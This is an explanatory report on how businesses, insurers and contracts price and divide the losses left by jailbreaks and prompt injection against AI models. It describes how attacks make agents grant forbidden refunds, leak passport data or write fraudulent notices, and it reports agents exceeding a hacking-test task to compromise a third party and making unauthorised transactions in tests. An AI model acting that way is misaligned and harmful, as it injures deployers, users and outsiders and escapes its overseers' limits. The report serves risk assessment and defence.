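# How enterprises and insurers price the residual risk of jailbreakable AI models

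## Jailbreaks, residual risk and who stands to lose

AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They also filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A business that builds a model into its product adds its own rules. For example, a shop's assistant may answer questions about an order but may not give discounts. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do something the developer or the business has forbidden. The controls sometimes fail, and a failure can cost money, for instance through a leaked customer file or an unauthorised payment. Residual risk is the risk of loss that remains with all the safeguards in place. Enterprises and insurers have to price it, either explicitly in an insurance premium or implicitly in a contract that leaves the risk with one side.

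Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* adds that the attacker already has legitimate access to the model, which matters for liability. A jailbreak can make the model do things it would otherwise refuse to do, but by itself it doesn't give the attacker access to other users' data or the systems around the model.

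In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and a model follows them when it reads the material for an innocent user. Microsoft calls a jailbreak a "direct" prompt injection, while *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI losses insurers say they will cover, calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect". Reserving "prompt injection" for hidden instructions makes it easier to trace who loses money, because the two attacks have different culprits. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The business can close the account, refuse a refund or sue, and the user is in a poor position to demand compensation. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection, with a claim against the business whose assistant harmed them, and the attacker may be a stranger who is never found.

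### What the safeguards leave

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems over two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. However, the effort required rose sharply between two models released six months apart. In tests on biological misuse, jailbreaking the earlier model took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than 7 hours and a newly invented attack.

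This progress is uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to get models to comply with other forbidden requests. Open-weight models are particularly hard to protect because anyone can download and alter their files. More capable models are not automatically more robust. When the institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to the effort and resources that developers put into defence. If that is right, robustness depends a good deal on which companies have a financial reason to invest in it.

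By July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, had estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models. It ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost, for an attacker with the same toolkit, of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber attacks alone, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker searching in this way would probably need more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

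These sums assume a low-effort attacker. FAR.AI notes that the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose tenfold with real expertise. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's documentation as showing that the UK institute's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the testers had reported, so FAR.AI's later failure to find a universal jailbreak is consistent with their results, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and could not verify how well OpenAI's final fix worked.

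GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is far harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59.0% for Sol, and 97.3% of high-risk biology requests, compared with 5.8%. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts by running attack programs against its earlier models. However, the tests leave out the extra filters in the public product, and half the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

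Prompt injection has also become harder. Gray Swan, a security-testing firm, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra in coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks. When the attacker had 15 tries at each scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Astra, while the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. Anthropic had earlier reported that its Mythos 5 achieved the best result up to then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, so the improvement is not confined to one company. OpenAI's automated attackers succeeded less often than Gray Swan's set. Astra resisted 99.79% of their injections, up from 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override the instructions of whoever had set the model up, which is the closest published measure of whether a business's own rules will hold.

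Even numbers like these leave some risk to insure, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A resistance rate of 99.79% means *p* = 0.0021, which gives about a 3% chance over 15 attempts and about 88% over 1,000. Gray Swan measured 8.5% over 15 attempts, well above 3%, which suggests that *p* depends on the particular set of attacks as much as on the model. The formula also assumes independence, but an attack that has worked once will probably work again until somebody fixes the weakness, so successes tend to cluster.

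OpenAI searched for new attacks on Astra, and one part of that work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. It found further jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits, and then put mitigations in place. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The company still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says that some universal ones probably exist for any model of this type.

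The number of jailbreaks is a poor guide to cost because jailbreaks differ so much in what they unlock. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. One of Anthropic's examples is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale measures danger to the world at large, which can be quite different from a business's losses. A jailbreak that wins a customer an undeserved refund costs the business money but gives hackers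 no new ability.

### Whose loss it is

Five parties can bear part of a loss. The developer trains the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the enterprise that builds the model into its product or internal work. The end user is the customer or employee who talks to the product. An outsider has no dealings with the product but is harmed by what someone does with it. The insurer takes on part of another party's loss in return for a premium.

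Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for insuring AI agents (systems that plan and take actions with little supervision), divide losses as insurers usually do, into damage to a company's own systems, data, operations or reputation, and legal liability when its AI harms somebody else. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, a deployer's own losses include leaked data, unauthorised transactions, and offensive output that appears under its brand. Outsiders lose when someone uses a jailbroken model to defraud them or break into their computers. If a court holds the deployer responsible for an outsider's loss, the deployer bears that loss too, and its contract with the developer may then shift part of it again.

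EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a documented case of the risk to deployers. Leung and colleagues list it as a "zero-click" prompt injection, one that needs no action from the victim. Researchers reported that data could escape through it, but its financial cost is unknown.

A deployer can also lose access to the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The order gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Testers had spent thousands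 of hours on that model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and the technique that Anthropic saw demonstrated had identified only a few minor software flaws, all already known. Access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Businesses that had begun to rely on either model went without it for nearly three weeks because of a reported jailbreak in which they had no part. Their losses are unknown, and a deployer that had planned only for attacks on its own product would not have anticipated the interruption.

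OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to a case of harm to an outsider, in which AI agents compromised a third party's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The company calls it the Hugging Face incident, after the firm that hosts AI models and data. The agents exceeded their task without any user jailbreaking them, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The case therefore illustrates the outsider's position more than the jailbreaker's method. The third party had not asked for the test and had no say in the agents' safeguards. The known effects were on OpenAI, which paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. The third party's losses are unknown. A malicious user could aim for a similar result through a jailbreak, since the ones that the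 UK institute found in GPT-5.6 supported long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

A model can do the same damage with no attacker present. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Even with a policy telling it when to ask for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% and leaked data at a rate of 4.5%. OpenAI built the tests to provoke errors, so ordinary rates should be lower. But a deployer that discovers a wrongful payment may have trouble showing whether an attacker caused it or the model made a mistake, and a contract or insurance policy may treat the two differently.

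### How insurance works

Insurance replaces an uncertain large loss with a certain small one. Suppose that 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. Pooling these risks makes the combined loss more predictable than any one company's. Together the companies can expect ten losses a year, or $10 million, and in most years the total will fall between about $7 million and $13 million. Each company pays a premium that must cover its $10,000 share of the expected losses plus the insurer's expenses, its profit and a cushion for bad years. The policy sets a retention, the first part of a loss that the policyholder bears, and a limit, the most that the insurer will pay. With a retention of $50,000 and a limit of $500,000 above it, a company that loses $1 million collects $500,000 and bears the other half. Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss from the cover. Retentions also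 reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer cannot tell risky customers from safe ones and charges them all the same. The risky ones then buy more cover, which raises the average loss and therefore the premium.

Leung and colleagues condense the traditional conditions for an insurable risk into six. Losses should happen by chance, be largely independent of one another, and have a maximum possible size. The insurer should be able to estimate their probability and size. The premium should be acceptable to both sides. The policyholder should not cause losses on purpose or through carelessness that being insured encourages.

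Jailbreak losses don't fit several of these conditions well. A deliberate attack can still count as chance from the policyholder's point of view, as burglary does, so the attacker's intent does not rule out insurance. Estimating the losses is harder. The attack success rates that insurers might use to set premiums changed several-fold between two successive OpenAI models, and Trout and colleagues doubt that statistical models based on past losses can keep up with such fast-changing technology. They also point out that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one weakness could produce claims from many policyholders at once, which would make the calculation for the 1,000 companies unreliable.

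By FAR.AI's figures, a model can cost $58 or more than $14,000 to break. An insurer that charges the same premium in both cases gives users of the weaker model a bargain, which could lead to adverse selection. These figures may not apply directly to a shop or an airline, which worries more about refunds and customer records than about the chemical, biological and cyber attacks FAR.AI tested. The insurer would also want to know what the deployer lets the model do, because a well-defended model with access to the company's bank account may be a worse risk than a poorly defended one that can only quote opening hours.

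### An invented travel company

The following example, including its losses, is invented. An online travel company uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent handles 1 million conversations a year, and the company pays the model's developer $200,000 a year for access, or 20 cents a conversation. The agent can look up bookings, read messages from hotels and airlines, change itineraries and issue refunds within set rules. The company is the deployer, and its travellers are the end users.

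| Event | Who attacks | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller talks the agent into a refund that the rules forbid | The traveller, by jailbreak | The travel company |
| Instructions hidden in a hotel's message make the agent send out a guest's passport details | Whoever wrote the message, by prompt injection | The guest, who may then claim against the company |
| A user gets the agent to write convincing fake airline notices and sends them to strangers | The user, by jailbreak | The strangers who pay the fraudster |

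The forbidden refund is small, and the company can find it in its own accounts. The passport leak is worse, since the company has to investigate, tell the guest and perhaps pay compensation, while the sender of the message may be out of reach. The company may never learn of the fake notices unless a victim traces them back to it. In each case the developer might have prevented the loss by strengthening the model, but it earns 20 cents from the conversation.

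## What buyers check before they sign

Before it signs, the invented travel company can avoid some of these losses by checking the model and deciding how much to let the agent do. A sensible buyer first rates the risk of the intended use, which determines how much checking is worth paying for. The risk depends on what data the system can read, what it can do without a person's approval, and who can send it text. An assistant that only quotes opening hours may need just a short form. The travel company's agent handles passport details, pays refunds and reads messages from hotels that the company doesn't control, so it needs the fullest check.

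A company that sorts uses only by its own possible losses will underrate the risk of some. The fake airline notices, for example, hardly affect the company's risk score unless its assessors also count harm to outsiders.

### Questionnaires and certificates

Buyers can rarely inspect how a developer trained and tested its model, so they send the vendor a questionnaire. One standard choice is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance for online services. The vendor fills it in itself, adding a justification and evidence. A typical question is whether the vendor reviews its audit policies every year. The questions follow the alliance's catalogue of safeguards, the AI Controls Matrix. The June 2026 version of the matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization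 Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

The Cloud Security Alliance's companion guidance on jailbreaks mostly covers whether testing takes place. Its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommend adversarial testing "where applicable". Its *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* ask auditors to determine whether the provider has formalised its technical audits, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system). Its *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* call for a new assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. A vendor could do all of this without telling a buyer how often attacks succeed. OpenAI, for instance, tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra against attacks, so it could truthfully have answered "yes" to a question about red teaming for either model, although Astra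 proved far harder to jailbreak.

Vendors can post their answers on the Cloud Security Alliance's public register. At Level 1 of the alliance's STAR for AI programme, no third party audits these answers, according to *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A vendor can have software validate its answers and earn a badge, still without an outside audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment of the vendor's controls.

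AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, puts more weight on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. The version of the controls reproduced by LatticeFlow AI requires an adversarial testing programme carried out by qualified third parties. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists a control that limits an agent to data relevant to its task and the user's role. Such a limit could have prevented the passport leak. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC reviews the standard every quarter and added controls for voice systems in January 2026.

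The older frameworks deal less directly with the model. Accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance, and companies cannot be certified directly against it. NIST's 2025 draft profile on AI and cybersecurity is also guidance.

| Scheme | Who checks | What the buyer gets on resistance to attack |
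|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An auditor reviews evidence, and AIUC runs technical tests | Test results, with retests every quarter |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | Evidence of a documented management process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless the buyer arranges it | Guidance, with no required result |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Level 1 | The vendor | A statement with the vendor's justification |
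| Cloud Security Alliance, Level 2 | An independent assessor | Evidence that the vendor has put controls in place |

A required test is more informative than a required process, but the buyer still has to find out what was tested. Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its agents to submit, and with which tools and data. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC accredits the auditors, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money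 if certified agents failed. That is a fair answer for agents that AIUC also insures, but if a certified agent without a policy failed, AIUC would lose only some of its reputation.

### Test reports and the buyer's own red team

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The travel company would care much more about Astra's resistance to prompt injection and to users who try to override a deployer's instructions than about its refusal rate for dangerous biology requests. OpenAI measured this resistance on its own test set-up, so the travel company would also want an outside comparison with rival models.

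MLCommons, an industry consortium, designed a benchmark that measures how much jailbreaks reduce a model's safety. According to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers first grade the model under ordinary conditions, then grade it again under a standard set of jailbreaks. In version 0.5, from 2025, MLCommons found that 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack. The average safety score fell by 19.81% for text models and by 25.27% for models that also take images.

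Using the same attacks on every model makes comparison easier, but the automated evaluator that marked the answers was often wrong, with a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of unsafe answers that it passed and of safe answers that it failed, a model whose true share of unsafe answers is *u* would have a measured share of 0.829*u* + 0.297(1 − *u*). A model with 5% unsafe answers would then score about 32%, and one with twice that share would score about 35%. A buyer could correct for this if the evaluator's error rates were the same for every model, but they may differ between models that write in different styles.

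The company's own red team can test the finished agent with the company's instructions, filters and permissions in place. The team could try to get forbidden refunds and plant instructions in mock hotel messages. Rare failures take many attempts to measure. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 300 failed attacks, the company can rule out a success rate much above 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean about ten successes in 1,000 real attempts.

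Comparing two strong models takes far more work. Suppose attacks succeed 0.21% of the time on one and 0.42% on the other. The company would need about 11,000 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software can generate that many, but if they are variations on a few ideas, they are hardly independent, and the company learns less from them than it would from 11,000 independent attempts.

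### Putting a price on what remains

Suppose 2% of the red team's attempts to get a forbidden refund succeed (6 of 300). The company expects travellers to make 1,000 such attempts a year, with an average refund of $300, so it expects to lose $6,000. It puts the chance of a serious passport leak at 4% a year and the cost at $500,000, which adds $20,000. It adds $4,000 for claims over fake notices. The total is $30,000 a year, or 15% of what it pays for the model. These estimates are rough. With only six successes, the true rate for refunds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the annual loss from refunds could be about $2,000 to $13,000. The figure for the passport leak is mostly a guess.

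Even so, the company can use the estimates to compare precautions. Stopping the agent from reading full passport details might cut the chance of a leak from 4% to 1%, saving $15,000 a year. Staff would have to handle perhaps 2,000 more requests at $5 each, so the restriction would cost $10,000 and be worthwhile. Human review of every refund could cost more than it saves. If the agent pays 20,000 refunds a year and each review costs $2, the company would spend $40,000 to prevent $6,000 of losses, so it would do better to review only the largest refunds. An added filter is worth buying if it prevents more in losses than it costs, including the cost of blocking honest customers.

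Once the agent can no longer read full passport details, the expected loss falls to $15,000 a year. A rival model that halved every attack's chance of success would then be worth up to $7,500 a year more to the company, compared with up to $15,000 before the restriction. Careful deployers may therefore be willing to pay less for robustness, because they have already removed much of what an attacker could gain.

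The company could also ask for a lower price, which would compensate it for the risk but not reduce it. Or it could keep a reserve. Setting aside $15,000 a year would cover the average loss, but a single passport leak would cost more than 30 years of contributions. A company that couldn't survive such a loss would need to buy insurance or give up the function that exposes it to that loss. If the agent saves less than it costs to run it, protect it and repair the damage it occasionally causes, the company should not deploy it.

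There is little good evidence on how often buyers reach that conclusion. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Those problems include much more than jailbreaks, and slowing a rollout doesn't mean cancelling a purchase. They do not say in their summary who paid for the survey. AIUC, which employs the lead author, would benefit if nervous businesses bought certificates and insurance.

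### When the model changes

A buyer that approves a system usually attaches conditions. The travel company might require staff to approve refunds over $500, keep logs of the agent's actions, and repeat the red team's tests whenever the model changes. It needs the vendor's help with the repeat tests because developers replace models on their own schedule. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tools to close on the day of the retirement. Zava (2026) cites this coincidence in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* and warns that a customer might have to rebuild its tests just when it needs them to assess a new model.

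The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US government agencies, has written contract terms that cover replacing an AI model. They took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that they apply when an agency buys a system in which a large language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new one alongside the old. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.

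The contractor must also report any material change that weakens the model's guardrails within seven days of identifying it. As Zava notes, the agency gets no advance warning, because the seven days start only when the contractor finds the problem. An agency could use a weakened model for weeks if nobody noticed. Many contractors resell a model that another company controls. If that company retires the model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can.

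Agencies may run their own automated tests on the system as their staff actually use it. They may also suspend use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause lets agencies measure robustness but leaves them to decide what result is good enough. An agency without test cases gains little from 30 days of access, and private buyers may lack the bargaining power to get the same terms.

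The people who negotiated the clause were more concerned about other issues than about jailbreaks. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only models that followed "unbiased AI principles", and White House budget office guidance in December added documentation and disclosure duties. GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would even have barred a system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) describe this as a significant practical concern for contractors whose products had built-in safety guardrails, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA dropped that restriction in June. Buyers also pay for helpfulness, and some want fewer refusals.

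The June draft let agencies test models without disclosing their test methods in advance, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass a particular test without making it more robust. Contractors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

Some groups still object to what agencies may test for under the final clause, which lists safety alongside "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, Corynne McSherry, considers unclear. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, also reports an industry group's concern that parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. If fewer companies bid, agencies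 will have fewer robust models to choose from.

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to withstand attempts to manipulate their behaviour. CIO Influence reports that compliance requires testing against attacks such as prompt injection. In May 2026, EU institutions agreed to move the deadline for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public buyers can include similar requirements in their contracts before then. The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI, updated in 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

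### Whether buyers can recognise a robust model

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, including bad ones known as "lemons". Buyers who can't tell the cars apart offer a price that suits an average one. Owners of good cars keep them because the offer is too low, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls with it.

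AI developers likewise know more about their models' weaknesses than customers do, and they choose how much to spend on fixing them. The travel company would pay up to $7,500 a year more for a model that halved attackers' chances. If a developer could provide this for $5,000 per customer, both sides could gain. But if the company can't recognise a robust model, and believes that half of those on sale are robust, it will offer at most $3,750 extra for any of them. A developer would receive this sum whether or not it had spent the $5,000, so it has no reason to spend it, and buyers who understand this will offer nothing extra.

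Certificates and published tests can solve the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell robust models from weak ones, if robust models pass and weak ones fail. This already happens to some extent. FAR.AI has published estimates that Claude Fable 5 would probably cost over 200 times as much to jailbreak as Grok 4.5. A buyer who reads them can see which model is more robust, so the lemons argument is weak where leading models differ this much.

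Buyers have more reason to doubt small differences in test results, partly because testers measure different things. OpenAI's and Gray Swan's injection tests gave very different results for the same model, Astra. If a rival published only one number, from a third set of attacks, a buyer couldn't say which model was safer. Results also go out of date. An AIUC-1 certificate reflects an annual audit, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly retest as well. Even between quarterly tests, a developer can retire a model with 61 days' notice.

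A model that resists almost every attack in a laboratory may do worse once a company gives it new tools, long instructions and a stream of outside messages. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to identify the exact agent, model version, tools and data that an audit covered. Buyers can also test the finished product themselves, as GSA's clause allows. However, each buyer then pays for its own tests and usually keeps the results private, so the next buyer has to start again. A bank or government department can afford this, but a small shop will probably rely on a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. A company with a suitable management process can get that certificate whether its model resists attacks well or badly.

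Even with better tests, buyers would spend too little on robustness that protects people other than themselves and their customers. The travel company will pay to protect its refunds and its guests' passports, but it has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from fake airline notices unless it expects a court to make it cover their losses.

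## How contracts divide the loss between developer and customer

Once the travel company has chosen a model, it signs a contract that settles who pays for many of the losses its checks fail to prevent. A small customer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. They may include an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's defence costs and damages for a defined kind of claim. A liability cap sets the most that one party can owe the other. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will work as its documentation describes, and the buyer can claim damages if the seller breaks that promise.

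### Anthropic's standard terms

Under clause K.1 of its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends a paying customer against claims that the customer's authorised use of the model, or the model's output, violates someone's intellectual property (IP) rights. If a publisher sues the travel company because the agent copied a guidebook, Anthropic hires the lawyers and pays any judgment. If a guest sues because the agent leaked a passport number, K.1 doesn't cover the claim, because it isn't about IP. The terms take effect when a customer accepts them or first uses the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice.

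Under clause K.2, the customer must indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's or its users' inputs, or to any use of the service that breaches Anthropic's Usage Policy. Suppose a user jailbreaks the travel company's agent into writing fake airline notices. The victims aren't party to the contract, so it doesn't stop them from suing Anthropic, for instance under product liability law. Their claim would relate to a user's inputs, and the fraud would presumably also breach the Usage Policy. The travel company would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, even though it had also forbidden this use of the agent.

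A prompt injection could have the same result. The contract defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the model, and the travel company's software submits the hotels' messages. A claim about instructions hidden in a hotel's message would arguably relate to an input, even though neither the company nor its travellers wrote the message.

For other claims between the two companies, clause L.3.a excludes lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. It caps remaining damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence. For the travel company, the cap is $200,000. L.3.b exempts indemnities from the cap, so there is no limit on what Anthropic may owe for the IP claims it has promised to cover, or on what the customer may owe for claims about misuse. If a jailbreak harms outsiders, the travel company can recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic,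 but there is no limit to what it may have to pay on Anthropic's behalf.

Clause K.3 narrows both indemnities. Neither side has to cover the other to the extent that a claim arises from the other's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement. The list does not include negligence. A successful jailbreak does not by itself put Anthropic in breach, because it provides the service "as is" under clause L.2. The travel company would have a better chance of escaping its duty under K.2 if Anthropic had failed to meet a level of robustness required by law. K.3 also removes the IP cover Anthropic gives the customer where the claim arises from the customer's inputs, or from combining the model with other companies' technology, as most deployers do.

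The party that pays for a defence also controls it. Under clause K.4, the travel company would choose the lawyers and strategy for a case about Anthropic's model, although Anthropic could reasonably reject a settlement that made it admit wrongdoing. The company might have to argue in court that the model's safeguards were adequate, then argue the opposite to recover its own losses from Anthropic. That second dispute would go to private arbitration, so other customers might never learn how the arbitrator interpreted the clauses.

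The customer also bears the cost of interruptions. Anthropic may suspend the service if it reasonably believes that the service is under attack or that the law prohibits providing it, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences. Under these terms, businesses that lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in 2026 would probably not have been compensated.

### Microsoft's conditional indemnity

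Microsoft makes one of its indemnities depend on the customer's safeguards. In 2023 it promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants. That November it extended the promise, now called the Customer Copyright Commitment, to the Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions for Azure OpenAI, the main ones of which took effect on 1 December 2023. The customer must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test its product for copied material, deal with any significant copying it finds, and keep a report of the results. If the product generates code or open-ended text, the customer must also run Microsoft's jailbreak filter in "filter mode", which blocks attacks. A customer that asks Microsoft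 to defend a claim has to show that it met every relevant condition. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers usually have six months to comply.

The jailbreak filter matters for copyright because a user might jailbreak a model into reproducing a protected text. Microsoft doesn't require the filter for image generation. The conditions don't apply to Copilots with fixed safety systems, since customers can't switch those off.

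Smith and Nowbar explain in *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers* that requiring customers to use the safeguards creates "incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". Suppose a company runs a writing assistant whose jailbreak filter prevents $3,000 of losses a year but costs the company $5,000 by blocking honest users. Without the copyright promise, the company would switch the filter off. If it values the promise at $4,000 a year, switching off the filter would save $5,000 but cost $7,000, made up of the $3,000 in losses and the forfeited promise, so it leaves the filter on. Outsiders benefit too, because the filter may also stop users who want help with fraud.

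The promise has a narrower effect on Microsoft. Microsoft pays if an attack gets past the jailbreak filter and leads to a copyright claim, which gives it a reason to improve the filter, but it owes nothing under the promise if the same attack leaks a customer file. The only requirement for the filter is that it be on, so a customer whose tests show that one jailbreak in five gets through can keep its cover, provided that it deals with any significant copying. OpenAI, which trains the underlying models, has a reason under the promise to make them more robust only if Microsoft passes on some of the cost. The user who attempts the jailbreak has no stake in the promise.

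### How the other providers compare

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms. The agreement includes a liability cap based on 12 months' spending and an indemnity for IP claims (ConductAtlas, *OpenAI Business Terms*).

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, since replaced, was harder on customers than Anthropic's terms because it required them to indemnify OpenAI for any claim related to their application, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. It was also more generous in one respect, since OpenAI warranted that its services would materially conform to their documentation. A successful jailbreak would have breached this warranty only if the documentation had promised some resistance to attack.

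Customers also agreed not to bypass safety measures or permit their users to do so. A customer that broke this rule could owe OpenAI for indirect losses, which the contract otherwise excluded, although the overall liability cap still applied. It is debatable whether a company "permits" a jailbreak that it tried and failed to prevent.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend the IP indemnity to outputs. A customer loses this cover if it or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features or restrictions. If a traveller jailbreaks a travel company's agent into reciting a guidebook and the publisher sues the company, OpenAI could argue that an end user ignored its restrictions and refuse to pay, even though the company did nothing to cause the claim.

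The equivalent conditions at Google and Amazon concern only the customer's own conduct. Google Cloud (2025) withdraws cover for an output if the customer disregards, disables, modifies or circumvents the filters and other tools provided. This wording dates from December 2025, and Google Cloud's summary of updates up to July 2026 lists no change to it. Under its May terms, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, withdraws cover if the customer interferes with the available filters or fails to enable them. The customer must also keep enough records to show that it qualifies. A company that kept its filters on would have a stronger case under either condition than under OpenAI's.

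Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, which their indemnities may not cover. Google's indemnity excludes them. AWS indemnifies customers for a list of named services, mostly its own. In August it added three more, including agents for software operations and security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A customer that uses another developer's model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building with AI models, agrees to separate terms for that model. Anthropic's terms apply to the Claude Platform on AWS.

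Google Cloud's general terms cap liability. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, the October 2026 version requires customers to indemnify Google for claims arising from their data and applications and from breaches of its use policy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and generate with it.

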